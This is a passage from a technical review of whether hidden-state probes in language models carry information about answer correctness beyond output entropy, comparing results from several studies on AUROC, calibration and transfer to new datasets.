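This fault would be even more damaging in a test of whether entropy is redundant. If compression removes entropy before the probe is fitted, adding entropy to the hidden states will seem to have no effect, even if entropy is useful.

Kirin then collected 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline added six facts about each question, including proof length, the number of rules and the correct option. No user would know the correct option for a new question, but Kirin included it because a probe could read it from the hidden states. The hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683.

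| Baseline | Baseline alone | With hidden states | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | +0.153 [0.047, 0.259] |
| Log-probabilities and six question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | +0.053 [−0.006, 0.109] |

The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 does not measure difficulty alone, because the first row uses the old combined probe and the second uses the repaired one. The smaller gain is also borderline statistically significant. Across 31 equally valid ways of dividing the questions into cross-validation folds, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

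Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. Among 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% (64% to 83%), compared with 52% for log-probabilities and question features. Hidden states therefore contain some information about the particular attempt that these token probabilities lack, at least in this task.

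Part of this information may be about how early the conclusion appears. In 185 of the 237 pairs available across all the questions, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of these pairs, but in only 52% of the others. Kirin notes that this would fit a model rushing to a wrong answer. Other tests were inconclusive. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K (45% to 61%), and 57% of 102 pairs with a related model on the logic task (46% to 67%).

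### Information in the visible text

A probe may beat the output probabilities simply because hidden states, unlike a few log-probabilities, represent the text. Kirin tested this by training classifiers on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. On the 237 same-question pairs, a classifier based on the frequencies of words and character sequences ranked 76% correctly, compared with 71% for the probe. In a separate analysis of these pairs, the probe and DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model Kirin fine-tuned for the task, both ranked 74% correctly.

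On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for the word-frequency classifier and 0.770 for DeBERTa. The hidden states thus revealed something about correctness that the log-probabilities did not, but a good text classifier could find much of it from the text alone.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a hidden-state probe with a baseline that used only the visible text of longer reasoning. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers at successive steps of the reasoning. The baseline used eleven text features, including the number and length of sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

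The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text baseline. The intervals for both differences excluded zero, but neither difference reached the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved the prediction. These results suggest that hidden states add a little to the text features, but they don't show how much the states would add to entropy.

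The probe's performance also depended on the kind of error. The researchers sampled several new continuations from various points in each wrong solution and checked how often the model reached the right answer. Some solutions could still reach it from every point tested, while others almost never did after a particular step. In the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of correctness to 47% of the recoverable solutions and 81% of those spoiled by a single step. Its confidence scores were still calibrated overall, which is possible because wrong solutions were a minority of the data.

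A second probe on the same hidden states reversed this pattern, giving lower scores to the spoiled solutions than to the recoverable ones. The researchers trained it mainly on the success rates of the new continuations. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But the reversal shows that a correctness probe can miss many errors even when its hidden states contain information that would help identify them.

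### Where entropy nearly matches the probe

In some direct comparisons, researchers found little difference between probes and entropy. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. One of them, DiffuCoder-7B, made five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks. The researchers kept the 19 tasks on which some attempts passed the tests and others failed, and ranked attempts only within each task.

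The probe had an average AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. Another confidence score, the probability the model gave to the finished program's tokens after the researchers masked them, had an average of 0.798.

The difference of 0.004 in average AUROC between the probe and entropy is too small to interpret with only nineteen tasks. Five attempts at a task give either four or six pairs of a passing and a failing program, so reversing the order of one pair changes the average by at least 0.009.

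The comparison also favoured the probe in two ways. The researchers chose the best layer using the same attempts on which they reported its AUROC. They also subtracted each task's average hidden state, which is only possible with several attempts at the same task. In another comparison, they used Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates text from left to right. Over 448 attempts at 56 tasks, the model's log-probabilities did slightly better than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677.

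Miglani and colleagues also tested whether their probe depended on programming style. They made small changes to working code, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so that some versions failed the tests. The probe separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 edited programs. The probe therefore detected more than broad differences in style, but they did not compare it with entropy in this test.

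Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, also compared a probe with entropy, but for a different target. They wrote physics problems in groups of four that differed only in a detail irrelevant to the answer. In one group, the problem was to find an object's kinetic energy, and each version gave a different floor area for the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules all four times, but its log-probability for that answer was 1.03 nats lower with the largest floor area than with the smallest. The researchers labelled a group as sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other, so a group could be sensitive even if every answer was right.

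The probe read the hidden states at the end of the prompts and averaged them over the four versions. On 135 groups, it predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier trained on entropy. The difference was 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, and establishing a difference of that size would take roughly ten times as many groups. The probe would have looked clearly better against a classifier with an AUROC of 0.651 that used only the words of the prompt.

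Which of the two did better also depended on the measure. The probe had a slightly better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), but entropy had a lower calibration error. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the stable groups, entropy missed 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe missed 71%.

Mishra and colleagues also added hidden states to a predictor that used nine measurements, including entropy, the answer's log-probability and the length of the prompt. This raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. But the predictor with only the nine measurements had done worse than entropy alone, so it was combining its inputs poorly. By the gain identity, part of the improvement may come from making up for this weakness. The full predictor's AUROC was only 0.045 higher than that of entropy alone.

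These results can't establish whether hidden states reveal more about correctness than output entropy does. The label comes from output probabilities, so the comparison may favour entropy. Sensitivity is also related to difficulty, and a probe trained to predict correctness predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, about as well as the probe trained to predict sensitivity.

### Baselines that use finished answers

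In these studies, hidden states add the most when the output-based baseline is weak, such as one built from two summaries of token probabilities early in the reasoning. They add less when the baseline covers the full answer and several sampled answers, although the gain was still substantial for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The direct comparisons between a probe and entropy used too few examples to show that either was better.

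Kirin tested whether the probe that had read only the beginning of the answer could improve an especially strong baseline, which used all four finished answers to each question. The baseline included each answer's length, log-probability and token entropy, the number of other answers that agreed with it, and the question features. Adding the probe made no measurable difference to the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate on accepted answers over all levels of coverage. The area changed by −0.0004 on the logic questions (−0.0014 to 0.0005) and by +0.0004 on GSM8K (−0.0003 to 0.0010).

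This comparison put the probe at a disadvantage because only the baseline had access to complete answers. When Kirin applied a probe to everything up to the final-answer line, it did improve abstention over a baseline of surface features. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of accepted answers were correct with hidden states and 88.4% without them. But this baseline did not account for whether the other answers agreed, and in more than half of the cases Kirin checked, the text had already stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line.

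The early probe still detected some errors that agreement can't reveal. Among 1,855 logic answers that agreed with every other readable answer to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77). Semantic entropy over the readable answers is zero in all these cases, so it can't rank them. But only 36 of the 1,855 answers were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy in this group by about two percentage points.

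## Does adding entropy improve an estimator that already reads hidden states?

A direct test of whether entropy adds anything needs a baseline predictor trained on the hidden states alone. Many studies leave it out.

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to judge answers from LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. One forest received features of the token probabilities, including entropies, and another received these features plus hidden activations. Adding the activations raised the AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.013 and 0.140, with the largest gain for LLaMA2-7B on CoQA (from 0.667 to 0.807). The main comparison has no forest trained on activations alone, so it doesn't show how much the entropies contributed to the combined result,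 if anything.

Their theoretical argument runs in the opposite direction from the determination argument. If a classifier predicts T from an input X and reaches the lowest possible log-loss, its output f(X) contains everything that X reveals about T:

P(T = 1 | X, f(X)) = P(T = 1 | f(X))

The input is then redundant given the output. But language models learn to predict the next token, not whether their answers are correct, so their token probabilities may not make the input redundant. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore expected activations to add information beyond those probabilities.

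Gemma-7B also processed LLaMA2-7B's answers. On TriviaQA, a forest using Gemma's features had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 for one using LLaMA2's own features. A second model's signals can thus be more useful than those of the model that wrote the answer.

### Adding entropy to a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, reports results for entropy alone, a probe alone and both together. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, an open-ended version of medical exam questions. They split each set of 1,000 into 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

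The correctness probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The researchers combined its estimate, p_probe, with one entropy-based score u at a time:

P(wrong) = σ(a + b · u + c · (1 − p_probe))

They tried three such scores:

- the mean negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no further generation;
- semantic entropy from ten sampled answers;
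- the output of a semantic entropy probe that reads the same position as the correctness probe.

The table gives the AUROC for each predictor. "Log-prob." stands for the mean negative log-probability, "SE" for semantic entropy and "SE probe" for the semantic entropy probe.

| Dataset | Model | Log-prob. alone | SE alone | Correctness probe alone | Probe + log-prob. | Probe + SE | Probe + SE probe |
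|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
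| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.707 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 0.647 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.753 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.654 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.680 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.635 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.749 |
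| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 0.551 | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.565 |

Averaged over the twelve rows, adding the log-probability to the correctness probe raised the AUROC by only 0.004, so the log-probability looks almost redundant given the probe. Semantic entropy does not look redundant, since adding it raised the AUROC by 0.031 on average and improved it in every row.

Both averages may be too low, because the combination often did worse than one of its inputs, which an ideal combination would never do. For Ministral on TriviaQA, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.783, but combining it with the weaker probe lowered it to 0.753. Semantic entropy alone beat its combination with the probe in seven of the twelve rows.

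A likely cause is that the researchers trained the probe and the combination on the same 700 questions. The probe has thousands of weights and can fit these questions closely, so its scores are more reliable on them than on new questions. The combination then relies too heavily on the probe. Phillips and colleagues call the resulting bias mild and used a penalty on large weights to limit it. But for Ministral on MedicalQA, adding a probe with an AUROC of 0.569 to semantic entropy reduced the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628, which suggests that the bias can be large. Replacing the logistic combination with a small neural network did not consistently help, so the combination's linear form is probably not the main problem.

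### The MedicalQA exception and confident errors

Phillips and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a probe improves on entropy when a system must keep its error rate below a target. For each target between 5% and 30%, they set a threshold on the 150 tuning questions, then measured the error rate among accepted test answers. The target calibration error is the average absolute difference between this error rate and the target. Adding the probe usually reduced it, but on MedicalQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the average over the four models from 0.41 to 0.49. The error fell from 0.598 to 0.374 for Qwen but rose from 0.196 to 0.532 for Ministral.

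The models answered only 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that this made the probe hard to calibrate. At that accuracy, 700 training questions yield only about 120 to 160 correct answers. Although MedicalQA is an exception for what the probe adds to semantic entropy, adding semantic entropy to the probe still improved the AUROC for all four models, by 0.010 to 0.059.

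The probe helped most where models were confidently wrong. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy. The probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Because semantic entropy can't distinguish between these answers, the 0.022 it added to the probe's AUROC must come from pairs in which at least one answer had nonzero entropy.

### Other tests of one-pass probabilities

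*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also tested adding the probability a model gave a sentence to a hidden-state probe that predicted whether the sentence was grammatical. The addition made no consistent difference across several model families and three datasets. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, recovered the sentence's average log-probability moderately well from the hidden states. The probability added little even though log-probability was only moderately correlated with the probe's score. Grammaticality is a different target from correctness, since a false answer can be grammatical.

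*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a much larger gain, using the entropy of the first answer token. The task was to predict whether at least one of six answers to a question was correct. For a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.877 for the probe and 0.879 for entropy. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone (interval 0.06 to 0.08). Since the probe and entropy had almost equal AUROCs, adding entropy to the probe must also have raised the AUROC by about 0.07.

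Getting at least one right answer in six attempts is easier than getting a single answer right. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%. A model can therefore have high entropy and still succeed when the entropy reflects several plausible answers, one of them right. The gain of 0.07 may not carry over to judging a single answer.

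In Kirin's logic experiments, adding log-probabilities and question facts to the hidden states also raised the AUROC, but the question facts may account for most of the increase. These facts are the same for two answers to the same question, so they can't directly help rank them. On the 73 same-question pairs, adding both lowered the share ranked correctly from 74% to 69% (58% to 79%). That is a difference of about four pairs, too few to show that the additions did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

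### Four signals from the same answer

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, used far more training data and more flexible predictors. Their main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, which answered each question either from memory or with passages that supplied evidence. They collected four groups of signals at each token:

- the hidden state at layer 17;
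- five probability features: the chosen token's probability, its negative logarithm, the output entropy, the maximum probability, and the gap between the two most likely tokens;
- the size of every attention and feed-forward update, and how much it raised the chosen token's logit;
- summaries of attention between the passages, the question and the answer.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network, which can combine features from neighbouring tokens, for each of the 15 possible subsets of these signals. They then added networks one at a time to a combined detector as long as each addition improved its results on validation data. They trained on questions from three datasets where each answer requires several facts, and tested on new questions from these datasets and on questions from three others where an answer usually requires one fact.

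Each of the weaker detectors corrected between a third and a half of the hidden-state detector's mistakes, which they take as evidence that the signals complement each other. But a detector that flagged answers at random would correct about half. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are wrong and each detector flags 700, as in their procedure. If the hidden-state detector misses 100 wrong answers, it must also flag 100 right ones. The random detector would catch about 70 of the 100 missed errors and clear about 30 of the 100 false alarms, correcting 100 of the 200 mistakes. A share below one half means that the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. The signals may still complement each other, but the share of corrected mistakes is not evidence that they do.

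The gains from combining signals are better evidence. The table shows how much the combined detector improved on the hidden-state network's AUROC, with 95% intervals.

| Test questions | Answered from memory | Answered with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | +0.007 [0.000, 0.014] | +0.005 [−0.001, 0.011] |
| PopQA | +0.007 [−0.000, 0.014] | +0.006 [−0.000, 0.012] |
| Natural Questions | +0.021 [0.011, 0.032] | +0.016 [0.005, 0.027] |
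| TriviaQA | +0.010 [0.000, 0.020] | +0.019 [0.011, 0.028] |

The paper's headline gain on the single-fact datasets is 0.016 to 0.021, but only three of the six results for these datasets fall in that range. The other three are between 0.006 and 0.010.

Some of the gain may come from combining networks rather than from new signals. The combined detector contained three networks that all read hidden states, and combining networks often improves predictions even when they have the same inputs. Combining three hidden-state networks trained from different random seeds would have been a fairer baseline. A detector that combined four networks, each reading a different signal, did slightly worse than hidden states alone on all three datasets of single-fact questions answered from memory, by 0.005 to 0.010.

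### How much the probability features contributed

The closest test of redundancy in this work compares networks that read two signals with networks that read one. For each pair of signals, Liu, Tang and Tung subtracted the better single-signal AUROC from the joint network's AUROC. The gains were close to zero for pairs that included hidden states. But combining probability features with attention improved on the better single signal in 17 of 20 comparisons across two models, with a median gain of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.064. We would expect this pattern if probability features were useful on their own but largely redundant given the hidden states.

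The best single network on the validation data used three signals, and adding the fourth did not help. This result is better evidence of what the networks could learn than of how much information the signals contain.

Liu, Tang and Tung also replaced the probability features in a trained network with their average values. For answers from memory, this changed 3.9% of the network's right-or-wrong decisions. The original decision was correct in 74.6% of those cases, so the probability features raised accuracy by

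3.9 × (0.746 − 0.254) = 1.9 percentage points

For answers with passages, replacing the features changed 2.8% of decisions. The original decision was correct in 58.3% of those cases, a difference in accuracy of about 0.5 percentage points. The interval for the 58.3% figure runs from 48.8% to 69.0%, which includes 50%, so the features may not have helped at all. Replacing the hidden states instead changed 38.5% of decisions for answers from memory and 66.8% for answers with passages.

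Even the gain of 1.9 points may overstate what probabilities add, because the researchers replaced them without retraining the network. The network had learned to use the probabilities, and one trained without them might have found the same information in the hidden states.

The experiment also cannot isolate entropy from the other probability features. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token is the most likely one, so two of the five features are identical and a third is their negative logarithm. The network could have used any of these, the gap between the top two tokens, or entropy. The share of the 0.005 to 0.021 gain that comes from probabilities is therefore unknown, but the near-zero gains in the two-signal comparison suggest it is small.

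### Token entropy and a geometric entropy

A low correlation between entropy and one summary of the hidden states does not show that entropy adds anything to the full states. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, studied such a summary, which they call geometric entropy. For an answer of n tokens, they arrange the hidden states from one layer as the rows of a matrix H and compute

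K = H Hᵀ,  S = −ln( ‖K‖² / tr(K)² )

Each entry of K is the dot product of two hidden states. ‖K‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and tr(K) is the sum of its diagonal entries. S is zero when all the states lie along one line, and ln n when they are all perpendicular and equally long. The researchers adjust S for answer length and average it over the layers.

Medina and colleagues describe geometric entropy and token entropy as statistically near-orthogonal, meaning almost uncorrelated. Token entropy can change while geometric entropy stays the same. Suppose an answer has two tokens, the model has a vocabulary of two, and the logits equal the hidden state. If the state is (2, 0) at both positions, the geometric entropy is zero and the token entropy is 0.37 nats. Rotating both states by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which makes the two vocabulary tokens equally likely and raises the token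 entropy to 0.69 nats. The geometric entropy is still zero because rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. A predictor given the full states could calculate the token entropy exactly in both cases.

Their combined score, called GLU, multiplies a token-level uncertainty score u by a geometric factor:

combined uncertainty = (1 + S̃) · u

where S̃ is the adjusted geometric entropy. It had an average AUROC of 0.676 across three models and six datasets, compared with 0.574 for LogTokU, an existing token-level score. But GLU also uses a different formula for token-level uncertainty. In the closest comparison with the same kind of token-level score, multiplying by the geometric factor left the average AUROC at 0.574. Most of the improvement over LogTokU therefore seems to come from the new token-level formula.

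The multiplication also limits GLU's ability to detect confident errors, which the researchers present as its main advantage. S̃ lies between 0 and 1, so the geometric factor can at most double the token-level score. An answer with less than half the token-level uncertainty of another will always have a lower GLU score, however much its hidden states vary.

### Reconciling the gains with the theory

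If a probe reads the final-layer state at a position, any real gain from adding the output entropy at that position must come from better use of information already in the state. If the probe reads another layer or position, or if the added score uses other sampled answers, the score may contain information that the probe's input lacks. In any of these cases, chance can also produce an apparent gain. The table shows which explanations remain possible for the positive results.

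| Added signal | Gain in AUROC | Probe reads one layer or position | Linear probe can't compute the signal | Too few labels | Other sampled answers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, Phillips and colleagues | +0.004 on average | possible | possible | possible | ruled out | possible |
| Semantic entropy probe, Phillips and colleagues | +0.012 on average | possible, if the layers differ | unlikely | possible | ruled out | possible |
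| Semantic entropy, Phillips and colleagues | +0.031 on average | possible | possible | possible | possible | unlikely |
| First-token entropy, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | about +0.07 for Qwen | possible | possible | possible | ruled out | unlikely |

A probe that reads only one position can miss useful information. Kirin added the hidden state at the last prompt token to a baseline of log-probabilities and question facts. Adding the states from the first 48 answer tokens still raised the AUROC by 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089). The correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues reads only the end of the prompt, so it has no access to hidden states from the answer, whereas the log-probability they added covers the whole answer.

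The networks of Liu, Tang and Tung read every answer token, and adding probability features to hidden states brought them almost no gain. This fits the idea that probabilities become redundant when an estimator reads more positions. But these networks were also nonlinear and trained on about 30,000 questions, compared with 700 for Phillips and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference mattered. They also read layer 17, which does not fully determine the output entropy. A cleaner experiment would train linear and nonlinear predictors on the final-layer states at every answer position, each with and without entropy.

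Adding entropy can improve a linear probe even when the hidden state already determines entropy. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the hidden state contains only the difference d between their logits. Let d be −3, 0 or 3 equally often, so entropy is high at 0 and low at −3 and 3. If answers are right 50% of the time at 0 and 90% of the time at −3 and 3, the best logistic regression on d gives d a weight of zero, because accuracy is the same at −3 and 3. Its log-loss is 0.543 nats. Adding entropy lets the regression separate 0 from the other two values, which lowers the loss to 0.448 nats.

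Real hidden states are less restrictive than this single number, and linear probes can recover some information about entropy from them, but the example could still explain part of the gains from log-probability, semantic entropy and first-token entropy. It is a poor explanation for the 0.012 gain from adding the semantic entropy probe, because that probe is also linear and reads a hidden state from the same position.

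That gain is more likely to come from better training or a different layer. Once trained, the semantic entropy probe generates no new answers, so it can only pass on information from the hidden states. But its training labels came from ten sampled answers per question, and they may have helped it find useful directions in the hidden states that 700 right-or-wrong labels were too few to reveal. Separating this effect from the choice of layer would require using the same layer for both probes and repeating the comparison with different numbers of labels.

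Adding the semantic entropy probe raised the AUROC by 0.012, while adding semantic entropy computed from sampled answers raised it by 0.031. The sampled answers may explain the difference, because they can reveal alternatives that one hidden state does not determine. But the probe is imperfect, so part of the difference may be information that was in the hidden states and that the probe failed to extract.

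Noise is the simplest explanation for the gain of 0.004 from log-probability. With 150 test questions, the bootstrap standard deviation of a single AUROC was typically about 0.04, ten times the size of the gain. The difference between two predictors is less noisy because they judge the same questions. If their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.95 across resamples, the standard deviation of the difference would be

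0.04 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.013

for one model and dataset. To reduce it to 0.002, so that a gain of 0.004 would be two standard deviations from zero, a test would need about 6,000 questions instead of 150.

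## Is entropy still useful when data change or labels are scarce?

Most of the tests so far used training and test questions from the same dataset, with hundreds or thousands of labels, and token-level entropy added little to a good hidden-state estimator. In practice, operators may have few labelled answers, and users may ask questions unlike those in the training data. Entropy may still be useful in these cases, even if it is redundant on the training data, because it is a single number that needs no labels, while a linear probe fits thousands of weights.

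### Few labels and many weights

Apart from randomness in the outcome, a predictor's error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data, because the predictor can't represent the true relationship. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the weights to a particular sample of training examples. A predictor that uses only entropy has high bias, because it can't distinguish two answers with the same entropy, however many labels it is trained on. A probe can have low bias, but its many weights give it high variance when labels are scarce.

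Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the average states for right and wrong answers are 2 apart. The best weighted sum of the entries has an AUROC of 0.92. For simplicity, suppose entropy is also a weighted sum of the entries, with its direction 60 degrees from the best one. The averages are 1 apart along that direction, which gives entropy an AUROC of 0.76. Entropy is redundant given the state because it is computed from the same entries.

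A simple probe takes its weights from the difference between the average states of n labelled answers, half of them right. Each entry of this difference has an error with variance 4/n. Over 4,096 entries, the errors add up to a squared length of about 16,384/n, so

AUROC ≈ Φ( 4 / √(2 · (4 + 16,384/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Labelled answers | Probe | Entropy, no labels |
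|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The hidden-state probe overtakes entropy at about 1,400 labels. With 256 labels, the best weighting of the two scores has an AUROC of 0.77, which is 0.14 higher than the probe alone, even though entropy is redundant given the hidden states.

Real probes need fewer labels than this. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes on Qwen-3-8B became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and that adding more brought modest gains. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a penalty on large weights stops a probe from fitting all 4,096 entries freely.

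Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that hallucinated and correct examples in paired data from three models with about 7 billion parameters differed mainly in their average hidden state. Removing the direction of that difference reduced detection to chance. A classifier restricted to one dimension still did worse than one that used the full state. Linear discriminant analysis, which also takes into account how the entries vary together, closed about 73% of the gap. For a state with 4,096 entries, this method has to estimate 8.4 million variances and covariances. The researchers used shrinkage, which pulls these estimates towards a simpler pattern, adding some bias but making them vary less from sample to sample.

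### Cues that stop working

More labels from the same dataset reduce variance, but they don't correct a probe that has learned a cue that fails on new data. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of law questions right, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. Entropy is low for 80% of the geography answers and 20% of the law answers, but within each subject it is unrelated to correctness. These are the numbers from case A, with the subject replacing the probe score. A probe that recognises the subject has an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for entropy, and adding entropy to the probe does not improve it.

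The new questions are about history and chemistry. In the hidden states, history resembles law and chemistry resembles geography, but the model gets 90% of the history questions right and only 50% of the chemistry questions. The probe therefore wrongly ranks chemistry above history, and its AUROC falls to 0.26. If entropy is low for 80% of the history answers and 20% of the chemistry answers, entropy's AUROC is still 0.64.

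Training an estimator on both signals would not have prevented this failure. Entropy was redundant in the training data, so the estimator would have given it no weight, and the estimator's AUROC would also have dropped to 0.26. An operator would need training data in which the subject cue sometimes fails, or some other reason to give entropy weight, to benefit from entropy on the new questions.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reported early evidence that hallucination probes do poorly on tasks they were not trained on. The researchers suggest that each probe may have learned peculiarities of its training task, and that a more varied training set might correct this. They also consider it possible that no consistent hallucination signal exists.

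### Raw and compressed features

Studies of different probes often change the features, prompts, labels and classifier all at once, so it is hard to tell which matters. Srey, Wu and colleagues compared 19 sets of features using, for each model and dataset, the same greedy answers, the same correctness labels and the same kind of linear classifier. They used five models and seven datasets of about 1,000 questions each. Three datasets asked for short answers, two for yes or no, and two for a choice among options.

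The features included raw hidden states, output probabilities, attention patterns and combinations of these. Three of the compressed ones are relevant here:

- the ten highest token probabilities at each position, averaged over the answer;
- the "lookback ratio", which measures for each attention head how much it attends to the prompt rather than to the answer so far;
- "internal variance", which consists of mean token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers.

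When training and test questions came from the same dataset, raw hidden states were among the best signals. States averaged over tokens and layers had a mean AUROC of 0.828, and the last token's final-layer state had 0.819. The lookback ratio had 0.824. Internal variance had a lower AUROC but the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.154, compared with 0.216 for the last token's state.

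The researchers then tested each probe on other datasets, both with the same answer format and with a different one. The probes' average performance fell, especially when the format changed. Raw hidden states and attention features lost much of their advantage, while internal variance and the ten highest probabilities kept more of their performance. More flexible classifiers generally transferred worse, as we would expect if they fit peculiarities of the training data more closely. The broad pattern held for both Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but the ranking of the features differed considerably between them, and no feature was best throughout.

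These results support compression more than they support entropy. Internal variance includes entropy, but its other two numbers come from hidden states. None of the 19 feature sets combines a raw hidden state with entropy, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding entropy makes a raw hidden-state probe more robust. Compression can also make probes unstable. Some of the features were single numbers, for which a linear probe mainly learns whether high values mean right or wrong. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions and ranked the same test answers in roughly reverse order. The researchers think this instability explains why two of the single-number features sometimes did better on a new dataset than on the one used for training.

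Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compressed hidden states by turning each layer's activations into a probability distribution with a softmax, then measuring how far the distributions of every two layers diverged. A 32-layer model yields 1,024 of these measurements. On the training dataset, a classifier based on them was at most 1.8 percentage points worse than a linear probe in the area under the precision-recall curve. On other datasets it was up to 2.9 points better, and its Brier score improved by up to 21 points. The probabilities therefore improved much more than the ranking. The researchers did not recalibrate their classifier's output, so a fairer test would recalibrate both methods first.

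Raw hidden states sometimes transfer better than other features. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic, and between Arabic datasets, in six models and found hidden states to be the most informative and transferable group of features. Removing the probability features generally changed performance little, so these features seem to have been nearly redundant even when the language or dataset changed.

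### Without labels from the new domain

Srey, Wu and colleagues also trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven datasets and applied them to longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. A second model split each text into claims, and the probes judged each one. The researchers compared these probes with others trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies, and with scores that need no training, including token entropy and semantic entropy from five samples.

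Pretrained probes with compressed features were among the best methods on average for Qwen, but scores that need no training were often as good or better for Gemma and Llama. Several combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance. An operator who has no labels from the new domain therefore has no clear reason to prefer either approach before testing them. The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues are a compromise, since they need no correctness labels and transferred better than correctness probes.

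### Changes of style, specialty and dataset in medicine

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested changes in register, specialty and corpus separately. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with its right answer and with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note and casual internet language. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then classified the given answer as correct or incorrect, and a linear probe was applied to their hidden states at the end of the question.

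The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in textbook style. The table shows how much this fell when one thing changed.

| Change | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
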